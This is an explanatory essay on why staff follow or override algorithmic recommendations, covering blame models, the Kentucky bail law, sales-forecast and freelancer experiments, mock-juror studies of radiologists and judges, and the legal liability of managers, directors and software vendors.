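An organisation that wants to know whether its staff defer too much would ideally compare how they treat good and bad advice without telling them which is which. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created roughly this situation. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool uses public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families.

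De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made. The screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so they were evidently using it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

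This is better evidence than an acceptance rate because it shows that the screeners' reliance varied with the quality of the advice. It doesn't show that they caught every wrong score or that their decisions were right for the children, since a correctly calculated score is still only a prediction, and the study compared their decisions with the score rather than with what happened to the family.

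The screeners also had the caller's account of what was happening, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. A score that didn't fit either of these would have looked odd even to someone who didn't know the software was faulty. A hiring manager who sees only a score of 40 has nothing to check it against, however willing she is to disagree.

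## Why personal blame can lead managers to follow a tool

A manager can have good grounds for disagreeing with her software and still follow it. Suppose it recommends rejecting an applicant whose last job was at a branch that closed, but she thinks he would probably stay. If she hires him and he leaves after two months, her superiors can see in the log that she overrode the recommendation and ask her why. If she rejects him, he goes to work somewhere else and nobody asks her to explain the decision. She mainly risks blame, meaning the informal or career consequences of a bad outcome, such as a smaller bonus, a damaged reputation or a demand for an explanation.

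McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who wants good outcomes, as her organisation does, but who suffers more from a failure if she went against the advice. They call such preferences recommendation-dependent.

### A penalty for failing against the advice

In hiring, rejecting an applicant is the cautious choice and hiring is the risky one. Suppose turning away someone who would have stayed costs the company 1, hiring someone who leaves within a year costs it 3, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. By the earlier cost rule, the company wants the manager to hire when 3p is less than 1 − p, where p is the chance that the applicant leaves within a year. The limit for p is therefore 25%.

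When the software has recommended "reject", McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal loss, which the manager suffers only if she hires the applicant anyway and he leaves. If that loss is 4, her total loss from a failed hire is 3 + 4 = 7, while the company's is still 3. She hires only if 7p is less than 1 − p, which lowers her limit to 1/8, or 12.5%.

Suppose the manager interviewed the applicant and put his chance of leaving at 12%. She infers from the word "reject" that the software has found something worrying, so she raises her estimate to 20%. That is a sensible use of the advice, and 20% is still below the company's limit.

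| Whose losses | Expected loss from hiring | Expected loss from rejecting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Hire |
| The manager's | 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Reject |

The manager rejects the candidate. The company loses 0.2 on average each time this happens, but it can't detect the loss because it never sees how the candidate would have done.

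The manager still thinks that hiring the candidate would be better for the company, so she isn't deferring to the software's judgement. She follows its recommendation because she alone would be blamed if she overrode it and was wrong. Over time this may turn into deference, because a manager whose opinion rarely changes what she does has less reason to form one.

The penalty matters most when she is unsure. If she puts the chance of leaving at 2%, hiring has an expected loss to her of only 0.14, against 0.98 for rejecting, so she overrides the software. As the penalty grows, the highest chance of leaving she will accept falls towards zero, and with an extreme penalty she departs from the advice only when she is certain. Blame of this kind would still let managers act on a fact as clear as Meehl's broken leg, but it would stop them from acting on the weaker private information they more often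 have.

A burden that falls on every override has a different effect. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits as one reason why people avoid departing from advice, and an audit can be a nuisance even if the hire turns out well. Suppose each override adds a paperwork burden of 0.5 for the manager, whatever happens afterwards. She then hires if 3p + 0.5 is less than 1 − p, which again gives a limit of 12.5%. But if the burden rises to 1, she never overrides a "reject", even when she is certain the applicant will stay. A company that asks for explanations only after failures is therefore less likely to lose its managers' best information than one that requires burdensome paperwork for every override.

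McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalty from loss aversion, the same heavier weighting of losses that helps keep defaults in place. If a manager takes the recommended action as her starting point, failing after she departed from it feels like an extra loss, even if nobody else learns of it. She may therefore stick to the advice without being afraid of her superiors.

### What the penalty costs the company

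In an artificial example, McLaughlin and Spiess give the manager and the software one piece of information each. Each sees a random number between 0 and 1, and the hire fails if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The software recommends "reject" if its number is above 0.5. With mistakes costing 1 and 3 as before, the company's average loss per applicant works out like this:

| Situation | The manager hires if her number is at most | Company's average loss |
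| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Recommendations, no penalty | 0.125 after "reject", 0.625 after "hire" | 0.188 |
| Penalty of 4 for a failed hire against "reject" | 0.0625 after "reject", 0.625 after "hire" | 0.195 |
| Unlimited penalty for a failed hire against "reject" | Never after "reject", 0.625 after "hire" | 0.219 |
| Unlimited penalties for mistakes against either recommendation | Never after "reject", always after "hire" | 0.500 |

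Here the company is much better off with the tool than without it, even if the manager faces an unlimited penalty for failures after she overrides a "reject", because the software's information is worth more than the information she holds back. But if she is also afraid to reject anyone the software recommends, she contributes nothing, and the company does worse than if she had decided alone.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such penalties never reduce the organisation's loss, and that in some settings giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. They consider having the tool stay silent in some cases, which is one way of making the right to overrule real. They also propose recommending the cautious option less often. In this example, with a penalty of 4, that moves the best cutoff for "reject" from 0.50 to 0.52, which removes only about 4% of the harm. The company would gain far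 more by reducing the penalty.

### Cover for following a lenient recommendation

Advice can also make a risky choice safer for the person who makes it. If the software recommends "hire" and the applicant leaves, the manager can tell her superiors that the software had predicted he would stay. Suppose this excuse reduces her loss from a failed hire from 3 to 2. She now hires if 2p is less than 1 − p, so the limit on the probability of leaving, p, that she will accept rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

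If an applicant has a 30% chance of leaving, the company's expected loss is 0.9 from hiring and 0.7 from rejecting, so it would rather she rejected the applicant. With cover, her own expected loss from hiring is only 0.6, so she hires. Cover therefore overcorrects for the penalty, which had made her too reluctant to hire.

But a manager who fears blame is often too cautious already. Suppose that, even without a tool, a failed hire means a loss of 5 for her, because her superiors remember it for years, and a loss of 3 for the company. Her limit is then 1/6. If a "hire" recommendation reduces her loss by 2, her limit rises to 1/4, which is what the company wants. Protection from blame can therefore improve decisions when it offsets a fear that existed before the tool.

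A penalty on caution could change behaviour in the same way. If the software recommends "hire" and the manager is penalised an extra 0.5 for wrongly rejecting the applicant, her limit is 1.5 ÷ 4.5, which is also 1/3. But she can be penalised only if someone notices the mistake. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that in lending and bail a mistake shows only after a lenient decision, since nobody can see whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. The same is true of rejected applicants, so cover is the more plausible explanation in hiring.

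People may also blame someone for choosing a safe option when they can see what the risky one would have paid. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), one participant chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of another, who then decided how much to give the chooser. Recipients blamed choosers for the lottery's outcome whether they had chosen the lottery or the safe payment. A fund manager who stays out of a rising market is in a similar position, because her clients can look up how much it rose.

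### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky's bail law of June 2011, which recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, makes it possible to test how protection from blame affects real decisions. American judges are largely immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so they mainly risk blame, which can bring hostile press coverage or a lost election. Albright assumes in her model that judges risk only damage to their reputations. Judges are rarely criticised for demanding money bail from a harmless defendant, but the press may criticise them if they release a defendant who is then arrested for something worse. After June 2011, a judge criticised for such a release could point out that the legislature had recommended it.

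Albright compares two theories. If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions, because judges could already hear each defendant's risk level and the state calculated it the same way as before. If a recommendation makes a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge, judges should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing.

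She analysed about 131,000 cases using two designs. In the first, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half.

Albright's other design compares defendants just below and just above the line between 13 points (moderate risk) and 14 points (high risk). After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Some of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because more of the people above the line had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation itself, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%.

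A rival explanation is that some judges became more lenient simply because they learned that a defendant was low-risk. Before the law, court officers could leave the risk level out of their phone calls to judges, but afterwards they had to include it.

To estimate how often judges had already used the label before the law, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label affected judges equally in both periods, they had used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation from 6.2 points to no less than 4.6. The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for these marginal cases.

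She also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see that these people were low-risk without a checklist, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Learning about risk can't explain most of the change, then, but blame is only one of the remaining explanations. A law that recommends release also shows judges how the legislature weighs the harm of detention against the harm of new offences, and some judges may have found that persuasive or thought they ought to respect it. Albright writes in her April 2025 paper that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability. Her abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website gives the broader finding that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is closer to what her designs can show.

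Even with this protection from blame, the judges still refused release without money bail to more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended it. The effect on who left jail was even smaller. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Many defendants who owe money bail pay it and go home, so sparing them the payment doesn't change whether they are released.

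Albright's evidence for the penalty is only anecdotal. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't match the defendant's risk assessment. A school therapist wondered how anyone could let a person go after a tool had rated them high-risk.

### Managers with a bad forecast

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested cover from blame more directly, by giving managers bad advice and a reason not to correct it. Their 143 participants, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all supervised staff and held budgets. Each played the head of a business that made walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. An adviser suggested a figure, which the participants could adjust. The adviser was a human marketing expert in half of the conditions and an AI in the other half, but the suggested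 figure was always the same.

The researchers knowingly chose an unsuitable forecasting method. It combined 70% of last year's sales with 30% of last year's forecast, so it lagged behind a growing market. For example, if last year's sales were 210,000 and the forecast had been 200,000, the method would give a forecast of 207,000, whereas 5% growth would take sales to 220,500. Participants could see five years of sales and forecasts, and they earned slightly more money for better forecasts.

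If a forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some participants learned that they could avoid writing it by leaving the adviser's figure unchanged, however wrong it was.

| Adviser | Average adjustment, no relief offered | Average adjustment, relief offered | Participants in the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
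| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | 43 and 23 |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | 44 and 33 |

When managers could avoid giving a justification by leaving a human adviser's figure unchanged, their average adjustment fell by almost half and their average forecast error rose from 16.98% to 18.40%. When the adviser was an AI, managers adjusted the figure slightly more if they had this option, and their errors stayed the same.

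The groups were small, and several of the results were borderline. The test of whether relief worked differently for the two advisers gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that errors rose with a human adviser was weaker still, with a p-value of 0.09 on a test for a change in one direction only. The researchers also dropped 82 of the original 225 participants for failing comprehension questions. If participants were assigned evenly, more of those who failed had been offered relief, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways.

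Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expected their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an algorithm. This is plausible in an office, but it doesn't fit the experiment very well, because managers were told they would get the same relief with either adviser. Some may still have acted as they would at work. Managers who felt more comfortable with AI adjusted its figure less when relief was on offer (4.48%, against 6.85% for the others), though that pattern was also borderline.

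People may simply have wanted to avoid a tedious writing task. Aschauer and colleagues argue that they would then have left the AI's figure alone as well, but this argument depends on the same borderline difference. They also concede that having to write 200 characters is a weak threat compared with losing a reputation. The result is still a reason not to assume that decision-support software protects people from blame whenever the rules allow it.

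### Bosses who cut bonuses after an override

Whether a manager should fear overriding her software depends on how her superiors respond. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment on this by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Some participants received an AI recommendation and could follow it or decide for themselves. Others played their bosses and set their bonuses. The bosses saw all of the recommendations, just one, or none.

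According to a ResponseSource press release, bosses paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's recommendation, even when doing so was justified and led to a better result. The release also says that people then followed the AI for fear of losing money, and that decisions got worse. It doesn't say how large the cuts were, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show whether they would matter to a real employee.

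If the bosses punished successful overrides as well as failed ones, the punishment resembles the paperwork more than McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty. A manager faces it even when she is right, so it can deter her from overriding the tool even when she is certain.

A boss who does this isn't always unreasonable. Suppose one manager in ten has information that makes 80% of her overrides succeed, while the others succeed half the time. A boss who sees one successful override should raise the chance that this manager is one of the well-informed ones from 10% to only about 15%:

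0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

So the boss has good reason to think a single success was probably luck. That justifies waiting for more evidence or asking the manager what she knew, but not paying her less than someone who followed the advice and got a worse result.

### Workers who hide their reliance

Observers can instead take an override as a sign of skill. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it. Less skilled workers have worse information and should always follow it, but they override it too often because they want to protect their reputations by looking skilled.

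*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether people rely less on AI when an evaluator is watching. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". If an AI disagreed with their choice, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would then score the workers, and the scores would help decide who got a second job at double the pay.

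In one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers each worker got right. In another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurately they would do the same task with the same AI.

When the specialist could see how much workers relied on the AI, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when their reliance was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at choosing when to switch.

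Almog explains this with a threshold. When a worker and the AI disagree, she should switch if she is less than 85% sure of her own answer. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, and this matters as much to her as 10 percentage points of accuracy, she switches only if she is less than 75% sure. A worker who is 80% sure then keeps her answer, although the AI is more likely to be right. The reasoning resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's, but here the worker expects to be marked down for following the advice.

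The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate each other's records. Raters had a chance of being paired with someone they rated highly and sharing in the rewards for accuracy. They penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker who expected ratings this harsh would switch only when she was less than about 50% sure of her own answer.

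Almog also asked workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasise: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. More than twice as many chose confidence when the feedback would also mention their use of AI. In one group, workers knew the HR specialist had been told that every worker had a strong record, but they still held back.

This experiment is larger and cleaner than the one on sales forecasts, and the workers had a real job at stake. But a freelancer who mistakes a bear for a dog loses only one point out of fifty, while a hiring manager or a judge can become known for a single case. The experiment shows how people protect their image when observers see their whole record, and they may act differently when observers see only their failures.

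### Tough ratings for a manager's own staff

A manager who has to rate her own staff may find software's advice unwelcome because following it could cause resentment and damage a working relationship. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm's score for customer relationships. In their paper, *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, they report that managers were less willing to use the algorithm when its rating was unfavourable.

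In this case, the blame would come from the employee being rated. A manager who gives a harsh rating may have to defend it to him the next week and work with him for years afterwards. If she gives a generous rating, most of the harm falls on the company, which may never notice. She could tell the employee that the software decided, but he knows she was allowed to change the score.

### Which way blame pushes

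The results conflict less than they seem to, because the people in these studies faced different observers. A manager's superiors may learn about an override only when they investigate a bad hire. They see that the software advised against it, but they can't see the good applicants she rejected. Following the software is therefore safer for her, especially if it recommends caution. A lenient recommendation protects her only if her superiors accept its source as something to blame. Kentucky's judges could blame the legislature. In the sales-forecast experiment, managers seemed to use a human expert to deflect blame but not an AI, although the rules promised the same relief with either.

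A manager also faces pressure to override the software when the people paying for her judgement can see how often she agrees with it. They may wonder what she adds if she never disagrees. This risk is greatest where they think only less able people need help, as Weitzner's model assumes. If they think instead that most overrides come from carelessness, she is safer following the software.

A manager may face both kinds of observer at once, and the two pressures don't necessarily cancel. Suppose she expects the penalty of 4 if she hires someone marked "reject" and the hire fails, and also a penalty of 0.5 each time she follows the software, for looking like a rubber stamp. For applicants marked "reject", the second penalty raises her limit from 12.5% to about 19%, closer to the company's 25%. But for applicants marked "hire", she now hires only if 3p + 0.5 is less than 1 − p, so her limit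 falls from 25% to 12.5%, and she rejects some good applicants partly because the software recommended them.

A company can change the pressure on a manager to follow or override a tool without changing the software, because it decides what her superiors see. If she overrides five of 100 recommendations in a month, a report listing those five draws her superiors' attention to the decisions she might have to answer for alone. A report showing that she accepted the other 95 may instead lead them to ask why the company needs her. The company could test the effect by sending each version to the superiors of half its managers, telling the managers which version their superiors receive, and comparing how often the two groups override the tool.

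## Whether following the tool protects the person who decides

A manager who follows her software to avoid blame assumes that people will judge her less harshly for a decision that goes wrong if the software recommended it. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the software is right and whether she follows it. Her employer, a court and the public see different parts of each case.

| What she did | What her employer can see | What a court can see | What the public can see |
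| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed correct advice | A logged agreement and a result that needs no explanation | Usually nothing, because nobody sues | Nothing |
| Followed wrong advice | A logged agreement and, if the mistake shows, a bad result | The harm, and records showing that the tool made the same mistake | The harm, and the tool's part in it if someone reports it |
| Overrode wrong advice | A logged override and a good result that may look like luck | Usually nothing | Nothing |
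| Overrode correct advice | A logged override and, if the mistake shows, a bad result | The harm, and a written warning that she set aside | The harm, and the warning if someone reports it |

The company may never notice that it wrongly rejected an applicant, but if he sues, a court can order it to hand over its records.

A manager who always follows the software will never override correct advice, but she will follow all of its wrong advice. Following it protects her only if people blame her less for accepting a wrong recommendation than for overriding a correct one.

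### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a bleed in the brain or lung cancer. According to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the jurors answered one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. Each juror read one of five versions of a case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

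| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that its false omission rate was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that its false discovery rate was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the radiologist did not fare clearly better with jurors than one who had worked without AI. The differences, 6 percentage points in the bleed case and 2 in the cancer case, could easily be due to chance. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI, by about 17 points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case.

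The AI's agreement gave the radiologist no more protection than she would have had without the AI. But once her hospital has installed it, she can't choose to be judged as if it weren't there. If she reports a scan as clear and turns out to be wrong, she is much better off if the AI also found nothing than if it flagged an abnormality.

Jurors' hindsight, an old problem in radiology lawsuits, may explain part of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. The radiologist's lawyer can reply that the bleed was much harder to see before anyone knew it was there, but that reply is weaker if the AI flagged it at the time. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein offers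 a different explanation, that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

A false discovery rate of 50% means half of the scans the AI flags are clear, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will often be right. A false omission rate of 1% means one in a hundred of the scans it passes as clear has an abnormality. These figures lowered the share siding with the patient by 24 and 16 points respectively in the bleed case, but by only 6 and 7 in the cancer case.

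Bernstein's team suggests that reminding jurors that AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of the radiologist. But the jurors may instead have used the error rates sensibly. A flag that is wrong half the time is weak evidence against the radiologist, and if even a tool with a 1% error rate missed the bleed, it was probably hard to see. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both rates favoured the radiologist. A false discovery rate of 5% would do so, because it would still remind jurors that AI makes mistakes but would make the flag strong evidence against the radiologist.

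The 1% false omission rate may also be less impressive than it sounds. If only one scan in a hundred shows a bleed, an AI that labelled every scan clear would have the same rate.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The team then tested whether it matters how the radiologist uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the follow-up, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged the brain-bleed case. In both versions, the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found. In one, she read the scan once, with the AI's answer in view. In the other, she read it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

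*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the one for a radiologist working without AI. The figure for working without AI comes from the earlier experiment, because the follow-up had no such group.

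The radiologist who read twice formed a view before she saw the AI's answer, and she also looked a second time. According to the preprint, either might explain the result. Which one it is matters to a hiring manager, because writing down a first impression before opening the score takes a minute, while reading every file twice could take days. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls the extra reading time a trade-off that each practice has to settle for itself.

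Jurors gave the radiologist credit for her procedure even though the extra reading didn't help the patient in the story, so a hospital that wanted only the legal benefit could require a first reading too hasty to add anything. Grayson Baird, a co-author, also worries that if radiologists stop disagreeing with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious, patients will go through the anxiety and expense of tests that the radiologist thought unnecessary.

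### Doctors choosing between the tool and standard practice

A doctor may also be able to defend her choice of treatment by showing that it was what doctors normally do. Legal scholars had warned that the law's preference for standard care would make it risky to follow unusual advice from an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

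Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with a new American sample. They added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The average ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received:

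| Dose given | AI's advice | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In this experiment, when the same dose caused the same harm, people judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed the AI's advice than if she had departed from it. But neither choice clearly protected a doctor who received unusual advice. In the 2023 sample, Americans rated accepting that advice (5.16) about the same as rejecting it and giving the standard dose (5.03).

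Tacconelli and colleagues call their American result a replication, and the pattern is similar. But the benefit of agreement for either dose fell by about two-thirds, from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 points in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may differ, since the researchers excluded about a third of participants in the first experiment and nearly half in the second. Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI, so we can't tell from them whether agreement is better than having no tool.

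### A judge who releases the wrong person

The public seems to treat judges differently. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. They recommended either probation, in which case the judge followed wrong advice, or prison, in which case the judge overrode correct advice. Ozer and colleagues expected agreeing with the algorithm to reduce blame and disagreeing with it to increase blame.

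In the first study, which pooled two samples totalling 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed the judge more for disagreeing with it than for deciding alone, by 6% of the scale. Both effects were small, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer also made no significant difference. Participants blamed the algorithm too when it had been wrong, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

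A second study, with 1,423 people, found effects in the same direction, but they were too small to be statistically significant. It did suggest why agreeing with the algorithm doesn't protect a judge from blame. Some participants thought a judge who agreed had let the algorithm do the judging, and they blamed the judge more for that. This explanation accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated effect of agreement, but Ozer and colleagues warn that the method used to calculate this is fragile. People who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than people who trusted experts least did. But most participants didn't trust experts enough for the override to increase blame overall.

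These results seem to conflict with Albright's finding that Kentucky's judges became more lenient once a recommendation supported leniency. The judges may expect protection that the public wouldn't give them. Or a recommendation from the legislature may protect a judge better than one from an algorithm, a possibility that Ozer and colleagues didn't test. A judge's career may also depend less on average opinion than on one newspaper or one rival at the next election.

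It is also unclear why jurors punished radiologists for overriding AI while the public didn't single out judges who did the same. One plausible reason is that the bleed was already in the scan, so the AI's flag showed that the radiologist could have found it. The crash hadn't happened when the judge decided, and a recommendation of prison doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen it. People may also see sentencing as a judgement about what someone deserves, which they expect a judge to make personally. The studies also used different participants, a few years apart, and different questions, one about a legal duty and the other about blame.

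### How far the mock cases can be trusted

All these experiments use vignettes, short written cases in which researchers vary a few details and assign the versions at random. The method is good at showing whether a detail affects people's judgement, but much worse at showing how large the effect would be in court. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and then discuss the case. Over several days of testimony, jurors might overlook the AI's flag, or the patient's lawyer might build the whole case around it. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, though lawyers negotiate settlements with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

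The vignettes also start from the harm, whereas the person deciding wants to know her risk before anything has happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that this risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance that a court will find her liable if harm occurs. Suppose a doctor has private information about a patient. She puts the chance of harm at 10% if she follows the tool and 6% if she overrides it. For illustration, borrow the rates at which jurors found fault in the brain-bleed case, 50% after agreement and 73% after disagreement:

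Follow: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0%

Override: 0.06 × 0.73 ≈ 4.4%

Overriding the tool is slightly safer for the doctor, even though jurors would judge it more harshly. With these rates, overriding is safer whenever it reduces the chance of harm by more than about a third. A doctor with good information may therefore increase her legal risk if she follows the tool only for legal protection. If she has only a vague doubt, following the tool is safer.

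### Professionals and company directors

To hold a professional personally liable for negligence, a patient or client must generally show that the professional owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. Agreement with a tool can be evidence of whether there was a breach, which depends on what a competent colleague would have done in the circumstances, but it isn't a separate defence. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their readings whether or not they rely on AI.

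If competent radiologists look at every scan themselves, a radiologist who clears a scan only because the AI did has breached her duty of care. She may still win a lawsuit over a missed bleed if it was so faint that a careful look would have missed it too, because her breach then made no difference. The standard of care can also change. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as more doctors use AI, because people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what is common.

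Company directors have more explicit protection. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. The director must reasonably believe that an outside expert is competent in the matter, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. The rule is written for experts who are people, so it doesn't fit software well. A sales forecast is also quite unlike a record of past sales, though a lawyer might argue that a software forecast counts as a company record.

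A director is better protected if a finance officer runs the software, checks the result and presents it to the board as her own report, because the director is then relying on the officer. But the report must be worth relying on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court refused this protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company after a twenty-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, who hadn't read the agreement. Directors who approved a merger because a dashboard showed green would have much the same difficulty. Australia's statute goes further by requiring directors to assess the advice independently.

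Many Delaware companies' charters spare directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so directors don't always need the protection for reliance. Few managers below the board have similar protection.

### When someone can sue the manager herself

The hiring manager is neither a director nor a licensed professional. If she chooses badly and harms the company, she may lose her bonus or her job, but a lawsuit is unlikely. Her main legal risk is a discrimination claim from an applicant.

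In the United States, most federal appeals courts have held that the main federal laws against discrimination at work allow claims against the employer but not against an individual supervisor. But Section 1981, a federal civil-rights law, allows claims against individuals for intentional racial discrimination, and New York City's law allows claims against employees for their own discriminatory acts. Managers can also face personal claims under federal wage and medical-leave laws, though using a hiring tool seldom raises those issues.

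Under Section 1981, following the software could help the manager, because an applicant has to prove intentional discrimination. If the ranking favours White applicants and she doesn't know it, she isn't intentionally discriminating by following it. She is protected by her lack of intent, not by her agreement with the software. If she knows about the bias and keeps using the ranking because she likes the result, the log showing that she followed it could become evidence against her.

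Britain's Equality Act 2010 can make employees personally liable for discrimination at work, but it gives them a defence if they reasonably relied on their employer's statement that the conduct was lawful. A "reject" on a screen is not a statement about the law, so it probably wouldn't count. A written assurance from head office that managers may lawfully use the tool would come closer. The manager's defence would then rest on that assurance, and the software's agreement with the decision would add little.

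### The employer, the vendor and *Mobley v. Workday*

Because individual managers are hard to sue, most claims over hiring software are against companies. An employer usually can't avoid liability by blaming the vendor. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. A new Colorado law, by contrast, divides fault between the tool's developer and the company that used it.

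*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley says more than a hundred employers using Workday's software rejected him, and he accuses the company of discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim over age. She later refused to dismiss the claims under California law because, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the company has its headquarters there.

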